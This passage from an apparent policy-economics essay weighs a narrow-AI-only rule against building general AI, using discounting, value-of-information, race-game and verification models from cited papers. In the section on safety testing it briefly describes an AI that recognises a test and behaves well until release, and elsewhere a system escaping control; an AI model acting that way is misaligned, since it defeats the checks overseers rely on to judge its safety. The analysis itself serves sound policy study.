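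His timing model gives a less uniform result. The table shows how long it is best to wait before launching if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The middle column assumes a successful launch only lengthens life, and the right-hand column assumes it also makes each year twice as good.

| Discount rate | Life only longer | Life longer and twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
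| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

If the launch only makes life longer, the benefit is extra years in the distant future, so impatient people have less reason to risk the years they already have. If it also makes life much better, the benefit begins at launch, and impatient people dislike postponing it. At a 3% discount rate, making life ten times as good shortens the best wait before launch to 4.1 years.

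Bostrom says that the effect reverses when the difference in quality is "sufficiently large", but under his formula it need not be very large. When safety improves by 10% a year, higher discount rates favour an earlier launch if life afterwards is more than about 23% better. When safety improves by only 1% a year, life has to be about 3.4 times as good. With no safety progress, the only choice is whether to launch, and a higher discount rate always lowers the acceptable risk.

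Even an infinitely good life after launch would not justify every level of risk. In the example with 10% yearly safety progress and a 3% discount rate, waiting would still be better if the current risk were above 34%.

For an ageing population, the assumption about quality of life may matter as much as the discount rate. Treatments that restored health would improve each year of life as well as adding years. If narrow AI produced medicine that relieved pain and disability, those treatments would improve quality of life by less, and impatient people would have less reason to hurry.

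### Whether wellbeing should count for less because of its date

Few people object to discounting future money to account for economic growth, but philosophers disagree about ρ, the rate at which future welfare itself is discounted. At a rate of 1%, one death today is as bad as about 145 deaths in 500 years. At 3%, it is as bad as 2.6 million. Longtermists, who think that improving the distant future is a moral priority, find this indefensible because they think a person's suffering matters equally whenever they are born.

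*The Discount Rate Is Not Zero*, an essay on longtermism, describes a common refinement that discounts future lives only for the chance that they will never exist. Since q and h already cover that chance in the break-even comparison, this view implies a ρ of zero.

One argument for discounting is that a zero rate demands too much of people alive now. If humanity could survive for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth a thousand years of everyone's wellbeing, so the present generation might have to give up nearly everything for tiny reductions in risk. A positive ρ avoids this by giving distant people almost no weight. A limit on how much the present generation must sacrifice would also avoid it, without discounting distant people's wellbeing.

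Freeman and Groom kept ρ, the rate at which society discounts future wellbeing, at 0.5% but acknowledged that good estimates of it are scarce. They favoured reporting the undiscounted benefits of very long projects alongside the discounted total, so that governments could discuss fairness between generations separately.

The dispute over discounting matters less within a single lifetime. The living people in Bostrom's model may reasonably prefer to have their own pleasures sooner, but a positive ρ in Jones's model gives people less weight because they are born later.

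### Temporary and permanent bans at a near-zero rate

Some comparisons come out the same at any discount rate. Ord looks for such cases among permanent losses and extinction risks in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*. In the simplest version of the running example, life is worth 100 a year with general AI and 85 a year under a narrow-only rule, and the difference starts immediately and lasts forever. If the rule leaves no residual danger, the break-even risk is 15% at any discount rate. The rate matters when the rule is temporary or the gains come late.

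The next table uses the same values of 100 and 85. The second column gives the longest ban worth accepting to reduce the launch risk from 10% to 9%. The third compares the benefits lost in a 30-year ban with those lost in a permanent one. The last gives the break-even risk for a permanent ban if general AI's advantage over narrow AI appears only after 50 years. All three columns leave out other dangers during the wait.

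| Rate on wellbeing (ρ) | Longest worthwhile ban | Loss from a 30-year ban, as a share of a permanent ban's | Break-even risk for a permanent ban with late gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 182 years | 3% | 14.4% |
| 1% | 18 years | 26% | 9.7% |
| 3% | 6 years | 59% | 3.8% |
| 8% | 2.3 years | 91% | 0.3% |

A near-zero discount rate supports a long temporary ban even for a small gain in safety, because a few decades are a tiny part of the future. It also makes a permanent ban harder to justify, because benefits in the distant future count almost as much as benefits today. *Astronomical Waste* implies that the loss would be far greater than in this example if only general AI could take humanity to other stars. At 8%, a 30-year ban forgoes almost as much present value as a permanent one, and a permanent ban is easy to justify if the benefits are distant.

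People who want a temporary ban also have to consider how they will feel when it is due to end. Many people discount the immediate future much more steeply than the distant future, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but hesitates at the edge. Governments could likewise agree to launch general AI in 20 years, decide on the day to wait a little longer, and do the same at every new deadline. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but that the danger would be greater if a single dominant developer or an international body controlled the date.

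## Deciding when the estimates are uncertain

To set a ban's end date in advance, a government would need to know roughly how dangerous general AI would be, how fast that danger was falling, and how much narrow AI would deliver. Nobody knows any of these well, and the break-even formula gives opposite answers for different values that informed people defend.

The table starts from the running example, where V₀ is 70, f is 0.5, p is 10% and q is 2%. Going ahead is worth 90 and staying narrow is worth 83.3. Each row changes one input, and a positive number means that staying narrow is better.

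| Input changed | Range | Staying narrow minus going ahead | Verdict changes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow share (f) | 1% to 90% | −21.1 to +5.1 | 73% |
| Catastrophe risk (p), with q a fifth of it | 0.12% to 20% | −14.9 to +1.6 | 18% |
| Residual risk (q) | 6% to 0% | −10.1 to −5.0 | Never |
| Value of a world with no further AI (V₀) | 20 to 95 | −31.2 to +5.6 | 84 |

Of f, p and q, the narrow share f changes the result most, by 26 points, and the residual risk changes it least, by 5. V₀, which measures how much better life could still get, matters even more than f, although it does not depend on how dangerous AI is.

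The ranking of the inputs depends on which experts' estimates of p are included. These estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and extending the range for p to 50% would make it the most important input, with a swing of 41 points.

The maximum acceptable risk is just as sensitive to assumptions. In Growiec and Prettner's calculation, a modest rise in risk aversion cut it from 0.28% to almost zero.

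### Why benefit and risk rise together

Changing one input at a time ignores the connection between the inputs. An AI that could transform the economy would be able to plan, act on its own and improve its own methods, and these abilities would also help it escape control. The forecasts quoted earlier fit this pattern, with both growth and the risk of catastrophe higher if AI progress is rapid.

Multiplying an average benefit by an average risk therefore gives the wrong answer. Suppose a narrow-only world is worth 85 with no residual risk, and general AI is equally likely to turn out weak or strong.

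| General AI | Value if it goes well | Risk | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90 | 2% | 88.2 |
| Strong | 130 | 38% | 80.6 |
| Calculated from the average value and average risk | 110 | 20% | 88.0 |
| True average of weak and strong | | | 84.4 |

Calculating from the average benefit and the average risk wrongly favours going ahead, because the benefits are largest in the scenario where the launch is most likely to fail. Averaging the outcomes across scenarios favours staying narrow.

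The break-even risk is also 5.6% if general AI is weak but 35% if it is strong. A 10% risk would therefore be too high for weak AI and easily acceptable for strong AI. Someone who takes the benefits from one forecast and the danger from another can reach almost any conclusion.

In this example, the best policy is to launch weak AI and forbid strong AI, which is worth 86.6 on average. But a government can follow that policy only if it can find out which kind it faces.

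### What it is worth to find out

Suppose general AI is worth 100, a world with only narrow AI is worth 85, and the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 40%. Waiting to learn the true risk reduces the value by 3.

| Choice | If the risk is 5% | If the risk is 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 95 | 60 | 77.5 |
| Stay narrow for good | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Wait, learn the risk, then choose | 92 | 82 | 87 |

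Waiting is the best choice because people can learn the risk before deciding, then launch if it is 5% and stay narrow if it is 40%. That knowledge is worth up to 5 points, so waiting is not worthwhile if the delay loses more than that. If the delay loses 3 points, waiting is best when the chance that the risk is 5% lies between 30% and 88%. Below 30%, it is better to stay narrow permanently, and above 88%, it is better to launch now.

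Information is valuable only if it could change the decision. If the risk were either 20% or 25%, staying narrow would be right in both cases, so it would not be worth spending resources to find out which was true.

The evidence also has to be accurate. If a study identified the true risk only 80% of the time, waiting for it would be worth 83.5, less than staying narrow permanently. The study would have to be right about 89% of the time to justify waiting.

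Under a temporary narrow-only rule, people would learn about f as well as p, because they could see what specialised systems achieved without building anything dangerous. Suppose f is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9 and the other inputs are those of the running example. Going ahead is worth 90, and staying narrow averages 84.8. If people could learn f before choosing, the average would be 92.5, which is 2.5 more than going ahead, so they should accept a delay that loses up to 2.5 points.

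Knowing how well safety research works is also valuable. In Gan's scenario, evidence that safety research was as productive as the baseline, instead of barely productive enough, would cut customers' losses by about two-thirds with no increase in risk.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The case for waiting is stronger when a launch is hard to reverse, because people can't try it and then undo a mistake. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20% chance of eventually proving disastrous, and half of the sectors using it then cannot switch back. The damage is one to five times what a sector produces, and it grows as the technology becomes more capable.

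If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear, so each quiet year lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. By the paper's formula, that chance falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the product of the chance that disaster strikes this year, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the total loss from being stuck.

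Surprisingly, a faster-growing technology should take longer to spread. If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Faster growth makes the possible damage grow faster too, and it puts more of the benefit in the distant future, where a few years' delay makes little difference.

The equations imply that no sector should switch for roughly the first 9 years at the higher growth rate, or the first 18 at the lower one, partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old. The best policy is therefore like a temporary ban that ends in stages, with the most harmful uses allowed last.

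The long delays depend on strong assumptions. The planner has no risk aversion, and the higher growth rate is just below the 4% discount rate, which makes the far future extremely valuable. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead. Disasters in this model reduce output but don't kill everyone, and extinction would be harder to reverse than anything the model includes.

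Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms switch to a new technology too early when they bear only part of the harm it causes. One remedy they propose is a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors choose freely whether to adopt the technology and keeps it out of high-risk sectors until a set date. Restricting general AI by sector in this way would preserve more of its benefits than a narrow-only rule. It would do little against loss of control, because a system that escaped control in a low-risk sector would not stay there.

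### Learning by using AI or by studying it

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2024), shows that the results depend heavily on that assumption. Gans compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only through use, and more use makes discovery more likely.

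His model has two periods. Suppose using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it turns out to be harmful, damage of 3 in each period. Without any learning, people should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below a third. Now suppose the chance is 40%, but full use in the first period would reveal whether AI is harmful, and people could then stop if it was. They would lose 0.2 on average in the first period and gain 0.6 in the second, so they should adopt it at once. The same is true for any chance of harm below 50%.

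If adoption is irreversible, learning makes optimists more cautious and pessimists bolder. With the same numbers, someone who puts the chance of harm at 25% should start at three-quarters of full scale, though without learning they would adopt fully. Someone who puts it at 35% should start at a little under half, though without learning they would not adopt at all.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
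|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

Gans's argument for early use is persuasive for the harms he has in mind, which are job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. It does not apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Early use could still help, but only if smaller accidents gave warning of larger ones before the damage became permanent.

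Gans also recommends funding several different AI designs, so that regulators have something safer to switch to if the dominant design proves harmful. Strong narrow systems could serve this purpose. A hospital that kept its specialised tools could stop using a general system much more easily than one that discarded them.

### Speed limits that move with the evidence

Regulators also face companies that know more than they do and are keener to go ahead. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study this problem when companies learn both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. They conclude that the best rule is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may advance in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as its own information changes.

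The cap works even when the regulator does not know what the company has learned. The company cannot exceed the cap, and it goes slower only if it has seen bad news or wants to keep the option of stopping. Because the company is more eager to proceed than the regulator to begin with, the regulator would agree with its caution. On average, the result is never worse than if the regulator had controlled the technology directly using only what it knew.

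A tax on development gives no such protection. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows that a company could keep seeing just enough good news to justify paying the tax and continuing, although the regulator, with the same information, would have stopped. The absence of a disaster could keep the company just optimistic enough to continue until one happens, so the possible losses have no limit.

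The 2026 paper adds that an adaptive speed limit is the only one of these robust rules that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. A narrow-only rule is also a cap, but a fixed one. To match this result, the regulator would have to raise the cap when evidence of safety arrived.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee assumes that the regulator's estimate of the danger is reasonable, that the cap is enforceable and that there is only one company to control. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them.

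### Letting test results decide

Safety tests can provide evidence for moving a cap. Bostrom models a developer who has finished a general AI system and does not know how dangerous it is. The risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, with an average of 50%. Safety work steadily reduces the risk, and the developer runs a test each time it has fallen by another fifth. A system's chance of failing the test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time.

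The best plan is therefore a rule for responding to test results, with no launch date set in advance. If we assume for simplicity that the danger stays the same between tests, one pass lowers the average estimate of the danger from 50% to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. Two passes lower it to 12% and three to 9%. Early tests are the most informative, and even several passes leave substantial doubt.

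Bostrom's rule usually leads to a launch within a year or two, or later if the system keeps failing the tests. Testing sometimes brings the launch forward and sometimes lowers the risk at launch. The gain is small on average because the tests are infrequent and not very accurate.

The model also assumes that a dangerous system usually fails the test. An AI that recognised the test and behaved well until its release would pass, which would make people more confident in a dangerous system. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing to act on bad results, since a company that would launch anyway gains nothing from the test.

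### Rules for people who distrust the odds

All of these calculations need probabilities. People who think the probabilities are too unreliable have proposed other rules, but these rules give different answers even in the simple example where the risk is either 5% or 40%.

A worst-case rule selects the option whose lowest possible value is highest. Launching could be worth as little as 60, waiting 82 and staying narrow 85, so this rule favors a permanent ban and gives no weight to what people could learn by waiting. A regret rule measures how far each option falls short of the one that would have been best had people known the truth, and selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 25 for launching, 10 for staying narrow and 3 for waiting, so this rule favors waiting, as expected value does.

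The precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, holds that when serious and irreversible harm is possible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone prevention. The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though experts disagree about the size of that risk. They acknowledge that the principle's exact legal meaning is disputed. Such an obligation would let states choose the means, which could be a rule allowing only narrow AI, a cap on risk or compulsory testing.

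The main objection to worst-case rules is that the most extreme scenario decides the result, so anyone can change the result by proposing a worse one. Suppose somebody adds a scenario in which a ban drives development into secret projects and leaves a 50% risk of catastrophe. The lowest value of staying narrow falls to 42.5, below the 60 for launching, and the choice required by the rule changes from a permanent ban to an immediate launch. Precaution can also support either choice, since the deaths that general AI might have prevented are irreversible too.

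Defenders can reply that a sensible worst-case rule considers only scenarios that the evidence cannot rule out. Koh and Sanguanmoo, for example, let the regulator keep its own estimate of the danger and apply the worst case only to what the company might know or want. Some limit is necessary because, in Gan's model, no policy can guarantee both a cap on risk and a deadline if regulators cannot rule out that safety research achieves nothing.

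People can also give the worst case only part of the weight. In the example, someone who gives less than 40% of the weight to the worst case and the rest to expected value still prefers to wait. Extreme scenarios also influence expected value, as the calculations with 10²³ future people showed. These replies make cautious rules workable, but somebody still has to decide which scenarios the evidence excludes, and that raises much of the same dispute as estimating p.

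### When a temporary ban becomes permanent

The case for waiting depends on people launching general AI if they learn that it is safe. They will not do so if the ban becomes permanent, as Bostrom fears.

In the example where waiting is worth 87, it beats a deliberate permanent ban unless the chance of getting stuck with the ban is above 40%, and it beats launching now even if getting stuck is certain. The danger of getting stuck matters more to optimists. If there is an 80% chance that the risk is 5%, launching now is worth 88 and waiting is worth 90, but launching now becomes the better choice if the chance of getting stuck is above 25%.

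A lack of evidence can also keep a ban in place. In Gans's model of learning by doing, a planner who allows no use learns nothing, so the estimated risk and the reason for the ban never change. Supporters of a temporary rule therefore need a source of evidence while the rule is in force, such as contained research or tests on existing models, because without one the rule becomes permanent.

Bostrom thinks the danger also depends on who imposes the pause. A leading company that slows down voluntarily is least likely to stop for good, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer than it should, especially if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence itself. A moratorium adopted for practical reasons would be easier to lift.

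A tightly enforced international ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because no country could continue development and show that it was safe. It could also require a powerful enforcement body that might become oppressive. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited agreement if the United States and China are level. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest data centres were idle.

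## What happens when one country or firm restrains itself alone

A country that adopts a narrow-only rule without such an agreement gives up every benefit that only general AI could bring, but removes only the risk that its own projects would have caused.

Suppose two countries can each build general AI, and a catastrophe would destroy both. The risk is 20% if both build it, 15% if one does and 2% if neither does. As in the running example, a country's future is worth 100 with general AI and 85 with narrow AI alone. The table gives the expected value for one country, leaving aside for now any extra advantage from being the only country with general AI.

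| Country's choice | If the rival stays narrow | If the rival builds general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stay narrow | 83.3 | 72.3 |
| Build general AI | 85.0 | 80.0 |

If its rival will build general AI anyway, a country that restricts itself to narrow AI ends up with 72.3 instead of 80. The break-even formula leads to the same conclusion. The residual risk, q, is 2% under a joint rule and 15% under a lone rule, which raises the break-even risk from 16.7% to 27.8%. A 20% risk therefore justifies joint restraint but not lone restraint.

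A country would gain from restraining itself alone if its withdrawal cut the risk to below 5.9%, which could happen if its projects were by far the most dangerous or if its rival depended on its research. It would also gain if it could buy enough of the rival's new medicines and products to recover about three-fifths of the benefits it gave up.

The rule lowers the risk to people elsewhere from 20% to 15%, so they gain from it as long as they still share in the rival's AI. If the restrained country had 4% of the world's population, each of its citizens would lose about 8 points, while each person elsewhere would gain about 5. A government that answers only to its own citizens could therefore reject a rule that would help the world as a whole.

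### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Cheating on a restrained rival is worth 85% of the value of sole possession, and joint restraint is worth 83.3, so a country gains by cheating only if sole possession is worth more than 98. Above 98, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building general AI whatever the other does, although both prefer joint restraint to a race. Below 98, neither gains by cheating on a restrained rival, but each still prefers to build if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

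If sole possession is worth 100, as in the table, cheating gains only 1.7 points. Military or commercial dominance could make sole possession worth far more than 100, and the danger of war could make it worth less than 98.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, give a general condition for racing. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them reaches general AI first and receives A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. Each country should accelerate whatever the other does when

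(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating against a slower rival. If x is 0.3 and coming first is worth 50 more than coming second, that gain is 10. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if c is 6 and a trust problem if c is 15.

The slower country in this model still builds general AI, so the model fits a slowdown better than a narrow-only rule. In the model, one accelerating country is also as dangerous as two, so slowing down alone removes no risk.

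Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until general AI arrives. If one cheats, both race from then on, so cheating gives an advantage only if general AI arrives before the other country reacts. If both paces are equally profitable in the meantime and general AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the gain from cheating falls from 10 to 1, and a cost of 6 is enough to hold the agreement together. The agreement fails once the chance exceeds 60% a round. Restraint is therefore easiest to sustain while general AI is far off. A strong narrow AI industry could also help by making the slower path more profitable.

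Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma because superintelligence would be so powerful. If it gave its owner a decisive military advantage, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the data centres before the project finished. Losing control of the system would be fatal, and even a controlled one would concentrate power in the few people who ran it. All three dangers lower the value of sole possession. Suppose sole possession would be worth 110 in peace but 50 after an attack. A 20% chance of attack would lower its expected value to 98, which would remove the temptation to cheat if mutual restraint were worth more than that.

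Each country would still have to trust the other. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for building alone, 1 for a race and 0 for restraint alone. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the order clear.) With these payoffs, a country should restrain itself if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. In the two-country example, it would need to be 75% confident if sole possession is worth 95, and 92% confident if the rival could also dominate it, reducing the value of restraint alone from 85 to 60. Katzke and Futerman's threshold is lower because they make joint restraint ten times as valuable as a race, while in the two-country example it is worth only 4% more.

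*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, models two sides deciding whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, nothing changes. A side that builds it alone either wins or loses control of it and causes a catastrophe. Building alone is attractive only if the probability of catastrophe is below W / (W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and some heads of AI companies have publicly put the risk at 10% or more. The threshold is 50% only if the loss and the gain are equal.

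A commenter on the essay pointed out that leaders who expect superintelligence to cure ageing may see winning as the difference between death and a very long life. That would raise W and the threshold with it, as in Bostrom's model.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a country in a race to deploy general AI will disregard the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose that deploying general AI costs 10, that it is 80% likely to be safe, and that a catastrophe would cost each country 100. A country with no rival should deploy only if safe AI would be worth more than 37.5 to it. A country that expects its rival to deploy faces the same risk of catastrophe whether or not it goes first, so it deploys once safe AI is worth 12.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If a catastrophe would cost 1,000, the threshold without a rival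 rises to 262.5, but the threshold in a race stays at 12.5.

Tan's model has no outcome in which both countries hold back, so it applies to a country that is sure its rival will go ahead. Abraham and colleagues' model leads to the same conclusion for such a country. A larger catastrophe can therefore give two countries a reason to keep an agreement without giving either one a reason to stop alone.

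Tan also shows how concern about safety can speed up a race. If a country thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, going first lowers its expected loss by 10 points. In his model this offsets the whole downside of deployment, so the country would go first no matter how little the AI was worth. If the country is right, withdrawing could even increase the risk, because a more careless rival would launch instead.

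He proposes two remedies. The first is to make developers put up money that they lose if they deploy general AI without independent safety certification. The second is to guarantee 40% of the gains to whoever comes second. This would raise the threshold in a race from 12.5 to 62.5, the level at which deployment is worthwhile once both countries' losses are counted. But it would be hard to force a winner with overwhelming military power to honour the guarantee.

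### Competition between firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms in the race, each puts a larger share into speed, so general AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect general AI to leave them worse off. A firm that quits would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so it may as well try to win.

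A firm that left the AI race should make it slightly safer, because the remaining firms would have fewer competitors. The benefit would shrink if its researchers and investors moved to those firms. Extra resources always speed up the race, but UChicago Harris (2026) reports that extra resources can also make it safer when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work. In that case, cutting computing power could make the race less safe.

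Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses how fast to improve its AI, while safety work advances at a fixed speed. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety work. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

Suppose a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 30%, and that safety advances at half of full speed. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, the firms cannot sustain restraint if racing creates a danger of less than about 5% a year. If the danger is above 20% a year, even a firm whose rival never slows down would gain by holding back for a while. Between 5% and 20%, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the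 other to do.

In one of their examples from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5% of its value. The loss is small because the leader starts racing again once the rival catches up, so the leader would lose more under a lasting narrow-only rule. The firms in their examples count only lost profits, and a firm that also cared about lost lives would slow down sooner.

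### How long a lead lasts

A leader that stops alone keeps its lead only until rivals catch up, and most recent estimates put the leading Chinese developers less than a year behind the American ones. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the gap at three to six months. A policy analyst quoted in AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* put it at about seven months, and Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that it was "several months or more".

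The gap in quality between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed. In March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 on a leaderboard based on users' votes, against 1,464 for the best Chinese one (The Next Web 2026, reporting on Stanford's AI Index). On the usual scale for such scores, users would prefer the American model in about 56% of direct comparisons. Votes on chat answers probably understate the gap, since Chan finds a clear American lead in mathematics, programming and long tasks.

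The United States has an advantage in computing power. The AI Futures Project forecast that the leading American project would use 15–20% of the world's AI computing power in 2026–27, while a Chinese national project could gather about 10%. China could make up part of the difference through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies, argued in May 2026 that the United States could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and the evasion of US limits on chip exports. Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026) quoted a US official who called distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

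If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a lasting American rule would delay general AI by only about seven months. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, that delay would cut a 15% risk to about 14%. The delay would be longer if Chinese developers rely heavily on American models, because stopping American development would then slow them down too. A rule adopted only by China would have less effect, because American companies depend less on Chinese models.

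The spread of Chinese models would also make a lone American rule hard to enforce at home. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Rhodium Group, 2026) reports that China has concentrated on spreading cheap models that nearly match the leading ones and whose weights anyone can download. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies using them. A narrow-only rule would have to bar these companies from using software they can copy freely. Because China emphasizes putting AI to use, much of the competition is over applications, where a country with strong narrow AI could still do well.

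Seven months is an average over many abilities, and the effects of losing a lead may last much longer. RAND has modelled how economic feedback can turn a temporary lead into a lasting constraint on a rival. If general AI sped up its own improvement, a country that stopped for a year might never catch up.

### What lone restraint can still buy

A country or firm that is ahead can pause briefly and still launch first. At Bostrom's illustrative rates for safety work on a finished system, a pause of three months would lower a launch risk of 20% to about 15%, seven months to 13% and two years to 10%. Most of the benefit comes early in the pause, so even a short lead is useful if the leader saves it for the final stage. Such a pause is a much weaker measure than a narrow-only rule, since the leader has to build general AI first.

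Safety research is valuable no matter who launches, provided the country shares it. Suppose a country's safety work cut the rival's launch risk from 15% to 10%. Staying narrow alone would then be worth 76.5, still less than the 80 from a race, but the gap would shrink by more than half. Shared safety work can also help rivals hold back together. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, if safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, the two thresholds would fall from 5% and 20% to 2.5% and 10%. A strict narrow-only rule would weaken this effect by taking general models away from the country's safety researchers.

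There is little evidence that rivals follow a good example. Several leading companies have adopted voluntary safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence that such measures work in the long run. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer path leads its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Without a convincing commitment, rivals would expect the firm to speed up again.

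AI companies have so far asked for a joint slowdown. More than 1,200 of their employees signed a statement in July 2026 urging the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone. In its endorsement, quoted by Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI says that "at some point in the future" AI progress may become so fast that the world will need to pace it. OpenAI names no date or level of capability, so rivals cannot tell when it would slow down or on what terms.

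A country can make a conditional commitment, promising to stay narrow for as long as its rival does. With this promise, the cautious country avoids its worst outcome, the 72.3 from restraint alone, and leaves the rival to choose between 83.3 and 80. It also keeps its bargaining power, since a country that has stopped unconditionally has little left to offer. Katzke and Futerman consider a public promise a weak commitment because a government that breaks it loses only credibility. They also doubt that any realistic commitment could bind states that think their survival is at stake. They rely instead on verification, so that each side can see whether the other is keeping its promise.

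### What verification would have to detect

Suppose inspectors have some chance of catching cheating in time, and that if they do, both countries race, which is worth 80 to each. The table shows how likely detection must be to make cheating unattractive.

| Value of sole possession | Value of undetected cheating | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 83.3 | 0% |
| 100 | 85.0 | 34% |
| 110 | 93.5 | 76% |
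| 150 | 127.5 | 93% |

Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that verification can be imperfect, but it has to be very good if sole possession would bring dominance. The table covers the case where a cheater caught in time keeps no head start. If the cheater kept one, inspectors would have to be even more reliable.

Large training runs are the easiest thing to detect because they need huge data centres that satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into chips could supply further evidence. Katzke and Futerman concede that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to build superintelligence with much less computing power.

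Inspectors enforcing a narrow-only rule would also have to determine whether a large data centre was training a permitted model of proteins or a forbidden general system. They would probably have to examine the training data or test the model, which could expose commercial and military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Coe and Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal too much. They think agreements work best when inspectors can easily distinguish the forbidden technology from civilian uses and when it is not yet part of the economy. Superintelligence meets both conditions and today's general AI meets neither, so a ban on superintelligence would be much easier to verify than a strict narrow-only rule.

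Inspectors would also need access inside companies, because developers use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. In the example with profit effects of 40% and 30%, suppose racing creates a danger of 6% a year and firms discount profits at 12%. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, firms would keep to a shared slowdown only if hidden progress was detected within about 11 months. If the danger were 8% a year, they would keep to it even if detection took up to about 2.7 years.

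Tan warns that accurate inspections can make the last stage before general AI more dangerous. While inspections show that neither side is close, both can be careful. If they show that one side is about to succeed, the other may rush out an unsafe system rather than lose. An agreement is therefore more stable if it keeps both sides well short of the ability to build general AI, for example by limiting unmonitored chips, as Scher and colleagues propose. Inspectors would then have time to detect cheating before the cheater could finish.

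## Who bears the costs and who gains

Even an agreement that inspectors could enforce would leave some people worse off, and their losses can't be seen in averages. Suppose ten people each consume $40,000 a year and general AI doubles their total income. With Jones's utility function and risk aversion of γ = 2, a planner who cares equally about all ten should accept a risk of up to 7.7% if they share the gain equally. If one person takes all of it, the limit falls to 1.5%, and the other nine have no reason to accept any risk.

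Extinction would kill everyone, so a rule that cuts the risk from 10% to 2% lowers each person's chance of dying that way by the same eight percentage points. At typical death rates in rich countries, that adds nearly four years of expected life for a 30-year-old but only about seven months for an 80-year-old.

### The old, the sick and the young

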